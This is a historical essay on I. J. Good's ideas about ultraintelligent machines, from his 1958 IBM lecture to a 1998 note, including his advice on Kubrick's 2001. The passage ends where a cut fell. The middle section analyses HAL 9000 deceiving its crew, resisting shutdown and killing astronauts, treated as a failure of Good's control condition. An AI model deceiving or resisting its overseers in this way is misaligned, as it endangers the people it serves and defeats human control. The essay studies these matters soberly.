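# I. J. Good's later views on ultraintelligent machines, 1967 to 2009

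## What Good had argued by 1967

Irving John Good (1916 to 2009) was a British mathematician and statistician. Outside statistics he is best known for a 1965 paper, which argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In May 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he was the main statistician under Alan Turing and later under Hugh Alexander and Max Newman. Turing used a Bayesian method to weigh evidence about German naval ciphers, treating probability as a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. Good spent much of his career defending and extending that approach, beginning with a book in 1950. In 1943 he helped to specify the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer for attacking German teleprinter ciphers, and according to his curriculum vitae (Virginia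 Tech, 2004) he produced more than half the theory for its use. He and Turing also talked about machine intelligence and automatic chess, as he told the statistician David Banks in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996). After the war he worked at Manchester University, in British signals intelligence and naval research, at an American defence institute and at Oxford, before moving to Virginia Tech in July 1967.

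Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* and continued to write about machine intelligence in Virginia. In an autobiographical note of 1998, he suspected that "survival", in the first sentence of the 1965 paper, should read "extinction". How much this changed his position depends on what he had originally claimed, and his early writings are more guarded than the passage most people quote from them.

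### From the Perceptron to the explosion

IBM hired Good as a consultant for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing. Good gave his assessment in a lecture on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In the simplest Perceptron he described, a grid of sensory points connects at random to a layer of "association units", and each of these connects to one of two response units. An association unit with x active excitatory connections and y active inhibitory ones gives an output of (x − y)v, where v is the unit's current "value". The experimenter shows the machine a shape and picks which response to reinforce. The machine learns only through this reinforcement, which raises v.

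Good was lukewarm about Rosenblatt's perceptron. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and nobody had yet reported the experiments properly. Good credited him first with choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity, including a $100,000 grant. The device was rumoured to tell squares from circles. Good thought this possible because, after enough examples, a new square would cover much the same area as one already shown to the machine. He still favoured mathematical work on networks of this kind, alongside programs for chess, logic and geometry. He guessed that efficient intelligent machines would combine a general-purpose computer with networks whose wiring was partly random.

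At the end of the lecture, Good went well beyond Rosenblatt. He argued that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and Good thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". His account of the explosion therefore included the possibility of human extinction about forty years before the 1998 note.

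Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a critical size. If so, the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. This speed concerned him, so he thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which puts it between about 1972 and 1988. Open Philanthropy (2016) read this as a forecast of both human-level machine intelligence and an intelligence explosion within a few decades. That seems right, except that Good's range applied only if such a brain was built within a hundred years at all, which he called "odds on". He was therefore less confident in a date before 1988 than the range alone implies.

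Historians often date Good's idea of an intelligence explosion too late. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) credits his 1965 paper with first positing it, while Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates it to his 1959 report. The idea may be older still, because when Good introduced it in the 1965 paper, he cited both the report and a book review he had published in 1951.

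Good told Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who explained thought by the joint activity of large assemblies of nerve cells, had provoked him to write the 1965 paper. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, also traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to these influences. He writes that IBM asked for the evaluation in 1960 and that the idea emerged in Good's talks two years later. These dates are wrong, since the lecture of December 1958 already contains both. It is more likely that Good already had at least the beginnings of the idea and that Hebb and Rosenblatt gave him a plausible way to build the machine.

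Good went back to the consequences in 1962, in a chapter called "The social implications of artificial intelligence" for *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of half-formed scientific ideas that he edited. In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good expected the machines to make "useful political and economic suggestions", which would be needed to address problems created by their own existence. These problems were milder than extermination. They were overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment once the main machines had designed efficient "low-grade robots".

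### The argument of the 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He completed a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. Most of its fifty-odd pages are about memory, meaning and information retrieval, and the famous argument takes up a single paragraph. The paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not stop to defend this. He turned to the brain, and when he reached the explosion a couple of pages later he made no use of the opening sentence. The argument runs as follows:

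1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

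The first three steps are close to a deduction. If people have built a machine that is far better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself, assuming there is room for improvement. The fourth step needs much more support, because an explosion requires the improvements to continue and to come quickly. If each new machine gains only half as much over its predecessor as that predecessor gained over the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain, and progress levels off. Good's definition doesn't exclude this possibility, and he gives no reason for saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

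Good addressed an obstacle from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

Between the lecture and the paper, Good also set a stricter requirement for the machine that starts the process. In 1958 it had only to be "good enough", but by 1965 it had to far surpass the cleverest person at everything intellectual. This makes it safer to conclude that the machine would lead to better ones, but the difficulty becomes the earlier question of whether anybody could build it.

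In August 1962, B. V. Bowden remarked on British television that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would not be worth its price. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

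The factor of two is a guess, for which Good offered no calculation. If the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines were very expensive, Bowden's point would stand and nobody would have a commercial reason to take the first stage. A remark later in the paper gives the guess some support. Good considered a baby's first grasp of the world more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development, and concluded that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. If that is right, the step from an ordinary mind to an exceptional one is comparatively short.

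Good thought the machine would probably be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, and would include a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters in place of wires. People would teach it much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement, and it would need to be very good at using ordinary language. Simulating every neuron of a brain at ten dollars each might cost a hundred billion dollars, far more than he expected anyone to provide. He hoped that what people and computers achieved by working closely together, "by say 1980", would bring in the large grants.

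In the conclusions, Good judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though nobody did. This forecast was looser than the one he gave IBM and concerned a more demanding machine. He said these conclusions were primarily his own opinions, which he thought unavoidable on such a subject.

### The docility condition

The docility condition in the fifth step applies only to the claim that people would no longer need to invent anything. Good's argument supports that claim only if the machine is docile, but he argues that the explosion would happen either way.

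Good's argument is also somewhat circular. He expected the machine to supply the method for controlling it, rather than proposing that people work one out before building it. But a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already largely under control. The 1959 report had at least given the designers the task of making the machines aim to serve people. In the 1965 paper, Good described how reinforcement might educate a machine, but he did not connect this with docility or say how anyone would check for it. He found it "curious" that people so seldom raised the matter outside science fiction.

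Many who quote the paragraph leave out the condition that follows "the last invention that man need ever make". J. J. O'Connor and E. F. Robertson, for example, put a full stop after those words in MacTutor's *Irving John Good*. Barrat rightly complains about this, because the shortened version makes Good sound like a simple optimist. But Barrat himself says Good thought the explosion "inescapable and beneficial", and "beneficial" is too strong. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". In the same sentence he wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative. He went on to mention the possibility that the human race would "become redundant", and asked whether a machine could feel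 pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one.

The paper contains three claims, which Good held with different degrees of confidence. He stated flatly in its first sentence that humanity needs the machine. He gave better than even odds that it would come before 2000. He made human control of the machine a condition, without asserting that it was possible. The claims are independent, so Good could later revise one without changing the others.

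### Why humanity was supposed to need the machine

Of the three claims, Good gave the least argument for the one he stated most flatly. He wrote that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and that machines might solve the social problems they caused as well as those "created by microbes and men". He was no more specific than disease and human conduct, and named no war, weapon or crisis in discussing the machine's value.

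The familiar list of dangers comes from Barrat. He writes that Good felt humanity was beset by "the nuclear arms race, pollution, war, and so on", and states this as fact. Later in the same chapter he is more careful, saying that Good "might have been thinking" of the Soviet Union, the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the fighting in Southeast Asia. Barrat also connects the paper with Bletchley Park, where machines had helped to defeat a mortal threat, but he says openly that he made this link in his own mind. He got the idea from a dinner with Good's friend Golde Holtzman, who told him that the war, the Holocaust and Turing's fate were what stirred Good's feelings.

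This is a reasonable inference. In the 1998 note, Good described the opening sentence as his words "during the Cold War", which supports Barrat on the general setting. The details are less certain. Good gave the first of the talks in October 1962, the month of the missile crisis, but he had finished his first draft seven months before Kennedy's death.

Some such background is needed to reconcile two of the paper's statements, that human survival depends on the early construction of the machine and that the machine's value may be negative. They are consistent if Good thought humanity's prospects without the machine were poor enough. Building it improves the odds of survival whenever humanity is more likely to survive with the machine than without it, even if survival is far from certain. The word "early" suggests that he also thought delay was dangerous. Good often reasoned in terms of expected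 utility, so this argument would have come easily to him, but he did not write it down or estimate either chance of survival.

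## Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001: A Space Odyssey

*2001: A Space Odyssey* began in the spring of 1964, when the director Stanley Kubrick wrote to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke recalled in *The Lost Worlds of 2001* that Kubrick wanted to make the "proverbial good science-fiction movie". They developed a film and a novel side by side, and both came out in 1968. In the story, astronauts travel to the outer planets in a ship run by a computer, HAL 9000, which kills most of them.

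Good advised Kubrick on the film in person and answered questions on camera for a prologue that Kubrick later dropped. His obituaries mention only the advice, although the interview is better documented.

### When and where Good gave his advice

Two accounts from Good's university, Virginia Tech, say he met Kubrick in Hollywood. According to the university's *In Memoriam*, Good went there briefly in 1967 to advise Kubrick on scientific issues. His friend and colleague Golde Holtzman wrote in the *Department of Statistics Newsletter* (2009) that Kubrick invited Good soon after he reached Virginia in 1967, because of his prediction of ultraintelligent machines, and that they spent a day playing chess and discussing the film. However, a later article from Virginia Tech's library places his advisory work before he left England.

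The production history favours the library's version. Kubrick made the film in England, where he began shooting at Shepperton, west of London, at the end of December 1965 and moved in January to MGM's British studios at Borehamwood, north of the city. He filmed most of the scenes with actors, including those aboard HAL's ship, during 1966, then spent more than a year on special effects. He took the film to MGM in Culver City, California, only in 1968, shortly before its release. Good lived about fifty miles from Borehamwood until July 1967. He had a fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and his 1965 paper also gives his address as the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire.

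Good therefore probably did not meet Kubrick in Hollywood in 1967. He probably met him in England before moving to Virginia, and "Hollywood" probably came into the story later, as a loose name for the film business. He could also have flown back to Borehamwood, but none of these accounts mentions a trip.

Holtzman may still be right about the rest. Good had been chess champion of Cambridgeshire, and Kubrick liked to play against his advisers. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also advised on the film. He recalled that Kubrick wanted to play him, and that he declined because he did not play well. Minsky could no longer remember the name of the studio, so Good's friends may also have forgotten where his meeting took place.

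The other biographers do not settle the date. In The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good*, Dan van der Vat wrote that Kubrick called on Good while making the film, but gave no date or place. Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, put the advice "much later" than Good's work at Oxford, which cannot be right, because Good left Oxford in 1967 and the film came out the following year. All five accounts appeared after Good's death, and the library's author admitted knowing nothing about him beforehand. The case for an earlier meeting in England therefore rests mainly on where Kubrick was working.

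How much Good could have contributed depends on when he met Kubrick. If they met before or during filming in 1966, Good could have influenced HAL's part in the story. By July 1967, Kubrick had already filmed the astronauts' scenes with HAL. Kubrick could still have changed HAL's lines, because the actor Douglas Rain recorded them near the end of production, but changing the plot would have meant reshooting those scenes.

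### The interview for the prologue

Good's interview shows that Kubrick's team already knew of him in 1966, a year before he moved. Kubrick's long-standing assistant Anthony Frewin told Barnes (2005), in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, that Kubrick was afraid people would take a film about extraterrestrial life for another story about bug-eyed monsters. Kubrick wanted to open with a prologue of scientists discussing the question, to show that it was serious.

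Roger Caras, who worked for Kubrick, wrote to 21 scientists and other thinkers in 1966, according to Film Stories' *2001*. Hunt (2006), in *Are We Alone?*, writes that Caras then travelled round the world with a 35mm camera to film them. Kubrick planned to cut the interviews down to ten minutes in black and white. He dropped the idea after the first screening for MGM executives, according to Jerome Agel's *The Making of Kubrick's 2001* (1970), which Scraps from the Loft reproduces in part. Frewin later searched for the footage and could not find it. He did find the transcripts that Kubrick's secretary had prepared for the editing, and he published them in 2005 as *Are We Alone?*

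According to Barnes, Good suggested that telepathic communication might be the next stage in human evolution and that computers might have personality traits. Barnes connects the idea about telepathy with the end of the film, where an astronaut leaves his human body behind. The connection is weak, because the ending shows no telepathy, and Clarke had already written about humanity evolving into a shared mind in his novel *Childhood's End* (1953).

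The remark about personality is closer to HAL. Good stood by it in 2005, when he was 88. He complained that his Windows 98 computer "tells lies and often forces me to shut down improperly", and said that people would call such behaviour neurotic in a human. He was joking about bad software, and neither the joke nor the original remark implies that a machine with a personality would be dangerous.

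Other interviewees discussed similar ideas, so Good may have been answering a question that Caras asked several people. Agel's selection omits Good but includes F. C. Durant of the Smithsonian Institution, who thought that machines able to feel pain and pleasure might become upset or have neuroses. The physicist Freeman Dyson doubted that electronic machines would get much further, and expected a machine comparable to the human mind to need biological materials.

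Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, came closest to Good's subject. He hoped that the superintelligent machine would not literally be "mankind's last invention", and mentioned the worry that such machines might decide they had no need of people. The phrase is so close to Good's that Feinberg or his interviewer probably knew the argument of the 1965 paper, directly or at second hand. Feinberg was not worried, because he thought that even a superintelligent machine would have only the motives that people gave it.

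### HAL's failure and the docility condition

HAL controls almost everything aboard the spaceship *Discovery*. In Clarke's novel, it monitors the air supply, the temperature and the hull, corrects the ship's course and keeps the hibernating crew members alive. It speaks perfect idiomatic English and can pass Turing's test, in which a machine counts as thinking if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. It can take command if nobody else is able to. Unlike David Bowman and Frank Poole, the two astronauts who are awake, it also knows that the mission's real purpose is to investigate signs of extraterrestrial intelligence.

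In the film, HAL predicts that a part of the communications system will fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and a twin computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. When Bowman and Poole discuss disconnecting HAL, it reads their lips. It then kills Poole outside the ship, switches off life support for the three hibernating astronauts and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock and shuts down HAL's higher functions by removing its memory units.

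The film never fully explains why HAL does this. Clarke gave much the same explanation in the 1968 novel and in his 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, although Olivares Rivera writes in *HAL, A Prompt* that audiences learned the reason only from the sequel. In the sequel, an investigator blames a conflict in HAL's instructions. Its designers had built it to process information "without distortion or concealment", but a presidential order required it to keep the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. In the novel, Clarke compared HAL's trouble to a human neurosis and added that HAL might have coped with it if nobody had threatened to disconnect it.

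HAL fails Good's docility condition. Good required the machine to tell people how to keep it under control, but HAL hides what it knows and fights the crew's only remaining method of control. HAL also shows how little an observer can learn from a machine's good behaviour, since it appears perfectly cooperative until its orders conflict. Its twin on Earth exposes the error, but by then HAL controls the doors and the life support, so knowing about the mistake does not help the astronauts contain HAL.

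Good's paper describes nothing like the cause of HAL's failure. HAL gets into difficulty by following orders, because the mission's planners told it to keep the secret. Good wrote of a machine docile enough to tell "us" how to control it, as though everybody involved would want the same thing, but HAL is docile towards the planners at the crew's expense. This also counts against Feinberg's reason for not worrying, since people supplied all of HAL's original purposes and the trouble came from conflicts between them.

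HAL is also much less intelligent than an ultraintelligent machine as Good defined it. In the novel, it can reproduce "most of the activities of the human brain" with far greater speed and reliability. It could win every game it plays against the crew, though its programmers have limited it to half of them for the sake of morale. But Clarke does not suggest that it is better than people at science or at designing computers. It never tries to improve itself or build a successor, so there is no intelligence explosion. Clarke mentions only that many people are worried about the next breakthrough in computing, and that these breakthroughs seem to come every twenty years, whereas in an explosion the intervals would get shorter.

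Bowman's success also depends on HAL's limits. He gets past HAL with courage and quick thinking, and he can reach the parts he needs to remove. A machine far more intelligent than humans could presumably foresee and prevent such an attempt. The film is therefore about losing control of a roughly human-level machine in charge of a ship, a more manageable problem than the one Good raised.

In 1958, well before Kubrick and Clarke started work on the film, Good had named the extermination of the human race as a possible outcome of ultraintelligent machines. Kubrick and Clarke wrote this story, and Good's help with it is not evidence that he had changed his mind about such machines.

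### What Clarke credited to Minsky and Good

Clarke named Good in the novel's chapter on HAL, where "Minsky and Good" show in the 1980s how neural networks can generate themselves to suit any learning program. Engineers can then grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. They never know its exact details, which would be "millions of times too complex for human understanding" anyway.

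This was fiction about a decade still in the future, so it does not record anything either man had done. Clarke credits Good with a way of building an intelligent machine, but does not mention ultraintelligence or an intelligence explosion, the idea for which Good is best known.

The passage is a well-informed guess about where Good's work might lead. Good had proposed a large neural network for his own machine, and more than twenty pages of the 1965 paper deal with assemblies of nerve cells and how they might represent meaning. Good (1959) had remarked that it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain "without understanding it", which is close to Clarke's point about the unknown details. Clarke himself seems to have added the idea of a network that generates itself to order.

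Minsky was also a reasonable choice. He had built a small neural network machine in 1951 and written his doctoral thesis on the subject. But neither man was enthusiastic about Rosenblatt's Perceptron, the best-known neural network of the time. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that set out the limits of such machines.

A few lines later, Clarke mentions an "old jest" that unskilled labour would always be an easier way to make brains. Good had answered an almost identical remark by Bowden in the 1965 paper, and Clarke might have found it there. But the joke was common at the time, and people often credit a version about astronauts to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, so the similarity is weak evidence that Clarke had read the paper.

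Clarke's account of the networks makes the docility condition harder to satisfy. If nobody can understand how a machine's brain works, nobody can inspect it to predict what the machine will do. Its makers must rely on its past behaviour and, as in Good's paper, on what it tells them.

### How much of HAL came from Good

The article from Virginia Tech's library concludes that HAL "presumably owed much" to Good. Van der Vat wrote more cautiously that Good "must have seemed the obvious man" for Kubrick to consult after his 1965 publications. Both claims are inferences from the resemblance between HAL and the machines Good wrote about, and neither writer names a scene or a feature of HAL that came from Good.

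Kubrick also sought technical advice from more than fifty organisations before production began. Minsky remembered Kubrick asking him whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be good, but that he doubted they would understand much of what they said. HAL understands everything, so Kubrick did not feel bound by his advisers' forecasts. One of the hibernating astronauts, Victor Kaminski, is named in honour of Minsky. The song HAL sings as Bowman disconnects it, "Daisy Bell", comes from a demonstration of computer speech that Clarke had heard at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s.

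Minsky also said that Kubrick told him little about the story and mainly wanted to get the background right. If Kubrick treated Good the same way, they would have discussed what a computer might plausibly do by 2001, and the murders would not have come up. Kubrick and Clarke did not need Good to suggest a murderous computer, since science fiction writers had been describing rebellious machines for decades.

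Good's clearest influence on HAL is in the novel's account of how engineers grew its brain, though Clarke divided the credit for that between Good and Minsky. Good may also have encouraged Kubrick to give the computer a personality, but only if he spoke to Kubrick, or on camera for Caras, before Kubrick and Clarke had decided what HAL would be like.

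## What Good wrote about intelligent machines at Virginia Tech

Good joined Virginia Tech as a research professor of statistics in July 1967 and stayed for the rest of his career. In November 1969 he became one of the first six University Professors there, according to his Virginia Tech curriculum vitae. The university renamed the title University Distinguished Professor in 1975. He told Banks that he had accepted the job on condition that he not have to teach. When the administration later asked him to give two lecture courses a year, he decided to retire. It raised the demand to four before anyone had seen his retirement letter. He became emeritus in July 1994 and kept his office.

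A photograph printed with the same interview shows Good with Fred Ordway, one of Kubrick's technical advisers, at the Borehamwood studios during the production of *2001*. The caption gives no date, but the picture confirms that Good visited the production in England and makes the story that he advised Kubrick in Hollywood even less likely.

### How much of his work concerned machines

Very little of what Good wrote in Virginia was about intelligent machines. *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (Good, 2003) contains roughly 800 items from after the move, including letters, reviews and reprints. About two dozen separate pieces, around 3 per cent, have titles about machine intelligence or game-playing programs, and nearly half of those concern chess or other games. Most of the rest are on statistics and the philosophy of probability. His main grant, from the US National Institutes of Health,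 was for work on estimating probabilities and ran from 1970 to 1989.

From 1990 he also wrote more than thirty items on special relativity, mostly to defend it against people who thought it contradicted itself. That is more than he wrote about machine intelligence in his whole time in Virginia.

These counts are rough, because a paper on another subject may contain a passage about machines. Good also edited a column of "partly-baked ideas" for the high-IQ society Mensa from 1968 to 1980. It contained about 800 ideas, some of which may also concern machines. Still, knowing Good only for the intelligence explosion gives a misleading picture of how he spent his time.

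Good kept up with the field. In 1967 he evaluated Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence for the British Science Research Council. Donald Michie, who had worked with him at Bletchley Park, co-edited the *Machine Intelligence* volumes, which included at least four of Good's pieces on machines between 1968 and 1982.

Good also disputed the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no machine could be a full model of the mind. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a sentence that the system cannot prove but that, Lucas argued, a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see to be true. A common reply is that the person can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and perhaps nobody can know that about a system as complicated as an intelligent machine. Good answered Lucas in two short notes, published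 in 1967 and 1969, the second titled "Gödel's theorem is a red herring". If Lucas were right, people would beat every machine in at least one intellectual activity, and an ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it, could not exist.

### The 1970 proposal for an association

Good returned to the social consequences of computers soon after he arrived. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, eight of which already existed, and used their history to predict what would come next. He mentioned, among the earlier machines, a British wartime codebreaking computer that was still officially secret.

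Good published this material in three forms. A 29-page chapter, "Some future social implications of computers", came out in 1971 in a book on cybernetics and conflict resolution. He listed the 13-page journal article of 1970 as a revision of that chapter, so the chapter is the older text even though it appeared later. A shortened version, "Computers in the future: for better or worse", appeared in a university publication in spring 1970.

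According to the article's abstract, an argument Good had already published suggests that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades". This is close to the 1965 paper's forecast of a machine before 2000, but allows for a later date. The abstract gives no probability. Because Good relied on his earlier argument, the article is better evidence that he still accepted the forecast than that he had reworked it.

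Good emphasised both the promise and the dangers of the machine, and suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers. This is the clearest change from the 1965 paper, whose docility condition left people with nothing to do about control until the machine existed. An association could start work beforehand, and its usefulness would not depend on the machine's cooperation.

The association is a modest remedy for a danger that, on Good's account, might include human extinction. A voluntary association can study and publicise a problem, but it cannot stop a government or a company from building the machine, and Good does not say in the abstract who would join or what powers they would have. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the opening claim of the 1965 paper, that human survival depends on the *early* construction of the machine. If that is true, any caution that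 delays the machine puts lives at risk. Good could have replied that an association might make the machine safer without delaying it, but he does not weigh safety against speed in the abstract.

The abstract also mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation. The name presumably plays on "push-button war", a common phrase for war fought with nuclear missiles. Good's 1965 case for the machine did not mention war, so the proposal gives some support to Barrat's view that the arms race lay behind that case. The support is limited, because governments could presumably use computers to cooperate without an ultraintelligent one. If such a scheme worked, it would weaken the case for building the machine quickly, since ordinary computers would have removed one of the main threats to survival.

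### The writings of 1971, 1979 and 1982

Good's other main pieces on the subject are a 1971 article, a 1979 magazine interview and the 1982 paper "Ethical machines". The only source used here for these pieces is his publication list, which gives their titles and publication details but not their arguments. Readers would need the published texts to learn what he predicted, which dangers he named and how sure he was.

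The 1971 article "Human and machine intelligence: comparisons and contrasts" ran to eighteen pages in *Impact of Science on Society*, a UNESCO journal. It also appeared in the journal's French edition and, in 1972, in a periodical on automation and public affairs. Good later listed it for a volume in memory of Turing. It probably reached a wider and less technical readership than most of his work, so it is a good source for his public position in the early 1970s.

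Christopher Evans, a British psychologist who wrote about computers, interviewed Good for the American science magazine *OMNI*, which published the interview in January 1979. Good had sent corrections to the transcript in April 1978, and he noted in his list that the magazine had left them out by mistake. He pointed out the editorial errors in a letter, "Intelligence vs. information", which *OMNI* printed in April 1979. The magazine printed another letter from him, "Newts in Dark Caves", in August.

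Anyone who quotes the interview should therefore check the words against the April letter. The errors may have been small, because Good often criticized editors over minor mistakes. He counted 21 misprints in one of his own papers, published a "law of misprints" and wrote an article on why authors should see page proofs. It is also not certain how recent the views in the interview were. The interview took place no later than April 1978, and Evans had already interviewed Good in 1973 for a series of recordings on brain science.

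"Ethical machines" is the most serious gap. It takes up six pages of *Machine Intelligence 10*, the proceedings of a workshop, and no other title on the list refers so directly to how an intelligent machine ought to behave. The most important question is how Good's idea of an ethical machine relates to the docility condition. A docile machine tells people how to control it. A machine that acts on moral principles might refuse an order it judged wrong, and people would then be relying on its principles instead of its obedience. HAL's crew would have been safer with a machine that refused to deceive them, but a machine with mistaken principles would be harder to correct if it could refuse orders.

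A machine's designers could write such principles in, or the machine could work them out from examples. Researchers on machine ethics have since shown that a program can derive an ethical principle from cases that people have already judged, at least within a narrow field. The main objections are that the program inherits any mistakes in those judgements, and that many principles may fit the same cases but give different answers in new ones. The second objection would be especially serious for an ultraintelligent machine, which would face choices that nobody had judged before. The title alone does not show whether Good proposed either method or considered these objections.

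### Dynamic probability

In the 1970s Good also worked on how a machine, or a person, should reason with limited time to think. Standard Bayesian theory, in which only new evidence changes belief, assumes that people already see every logical consequence of what they know, so they should be certain of every theorem that follows from axioms they accept. No real person or machine can do this. Good used the term "dynamic probability", and earlier "evolving probability", for a degree of belief that changes through calculation alone. He applied it to computer chess in a 1976 paper, which he republished in *Machine Intelligence 8* the following year.

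Chess makes a good example because the rules and the position on the board already settle who wins with best play. Good described to Banks how players think: if I go there, he might go there, and so on through a tree of moves, with a judgement of the position at the end of each branch. Suppose a program is considering a rook sacrifice, and the opponent has four possible replies. The sacrifice wins only if all four replies lose. From a quick look, the program gives each reply an 80 per cent chance of losing, and it treats the four as independent. The probability that the sacrifice wins is then

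0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The program now analyses the first reply fully and finds that the reply loses. Three uncertain replies remain, so the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. If the second and third replies also lose, it rises to 0.64 and then to 0.8. If the fourth reply saves the opponent, it drops to zero. The probability changes even though no piece has moved and the program has gained no information about the position that the rules did not already imply.

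These changes must still average out to the program's current probability. Before the program analyses the first reply, it assigns probability 0.8 to ending up at 0.51 and 0.2 to ending up at zero. The average is 0.8 × 0.51 ≈ 0.41, its starting probability. A consistent program therefore cannot expect further analysis to raise or lower its probability on average, because it should already have made any change it could expect.

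The same numbers show when it is worth thinking for longer. Suppose the program also has a quiet move that wins half the time, and a failed sacrifice loses the game. Without further analysis it should play the quiet move, since 0.5 is better than 0.41. If it first analyses all four replies, it can play the sacrifice when it works and the quiet move when it does not, and its chance of winning becomes

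0.41 + (0.59 × 0.5) ≈ 0.70.

The analysis is worth about 0.2 of a win, and the program should carry it out if the time on its clock is worth less than that.

If the fourth reply does save the opponent, the sacrifice could never have won, so the program gave a probability of 0.41 to something impossible, which the usual laws of probability forbid. A defender can answer this logical objection by saying that the probability reflects only the calculation done so far, but must then explain which of the usual laws still hold halfway through a calculation. The objection clearly interested Good, who published a short note in 1981 arguing that dynamic probability does not contradict *reductio ad absurdum*, the method of proof that assumes a statement and derives a contradiction from it. He added an example from number theory in 1987.

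Dynamic probability also bears on the control of machines, although Good's titles on it mention only chess, knowledge and mathematics. The makers of a machine might know every line of its program and still be unsure what it would do, because working that out could take more calculation than they could manage. If thought alone can justify a change in belief, Good could have changed his mind about ultraintelligent machines without any new event to prompt him, and a biographer who looks only for such an event might miss the change.

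### What Good told Banks in 1993

In December 1993 Good, then 77, told Banks that when he wrote the 1965 paper he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine". He added that brains use both methods, since they work in parallel and also use language and reasoning. Evolution can produce a compromise between two methods when that works better. He thought people easily oversimplify complex systems such as brains when discussing them, a mistake he called "Occam's lobotomy".

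Good's view of how to build the machine had hardly changed since his 1958 lecture to IBM, in which he had also expected a combination of the two.

Good did not tell Banks when the machine would be built, or mention any dangers or remedies. The forecast in the 1965 paper had seven years left, and he neither defended nor withdrew it. He was willing to admit that he had been wrong about computers in the 1940s, when he thought one machine would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles. But Banks did not ask about the risks or the forecast before moving on to Good's next job, so Good's silence is weak evidence of what he believed.

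Good said he wanted to work on numerical patterns in the masses of subatomic particles and on the use of probability in deciding legal responsibility, but he did not mention ultraintelligent machines. In the publication list, too, no title between "Ethical machines" in 1982 and the note of 1998 mentions such machines or their dangers. But he had not lost interest altogether. In 1991 he gave a colloquium on intelligence and creativity, and in 1997 he wrote an endorsement for the dust jacket of George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a book about the evolution of machine intelligence.

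## The 1998 note that changed "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an international engineering institute, gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award. According to the society's online profile, the award recognised his codebreaking at Bletchley Park and his work on Colossus and the Manchester Mark I, an early stored-program computer. The citation does not mention his ideas about ultraintelligent machines.

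By Barrat's account, the society asked Good for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. Good wrote one in the third person and sent it in, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it after Good's death, when he went to Blacksburg to talk to Good's friends for *Our Final Invention* (2013), his book on the dangers of artificial intelligence. He asked Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980 and looked after his paperwork, whether Good ever discussed the intelligence explosion. She said that he had changed his mind about it, but that she would have to check his papers before saying more. On Barrat's last day in town she remembered the award and gave him a copy of the biography with some other papers.

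Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew the biography existed. If Good submitted it, somebody at the Computer Society must have received it, but may not have read it closely.

### What Good wrote

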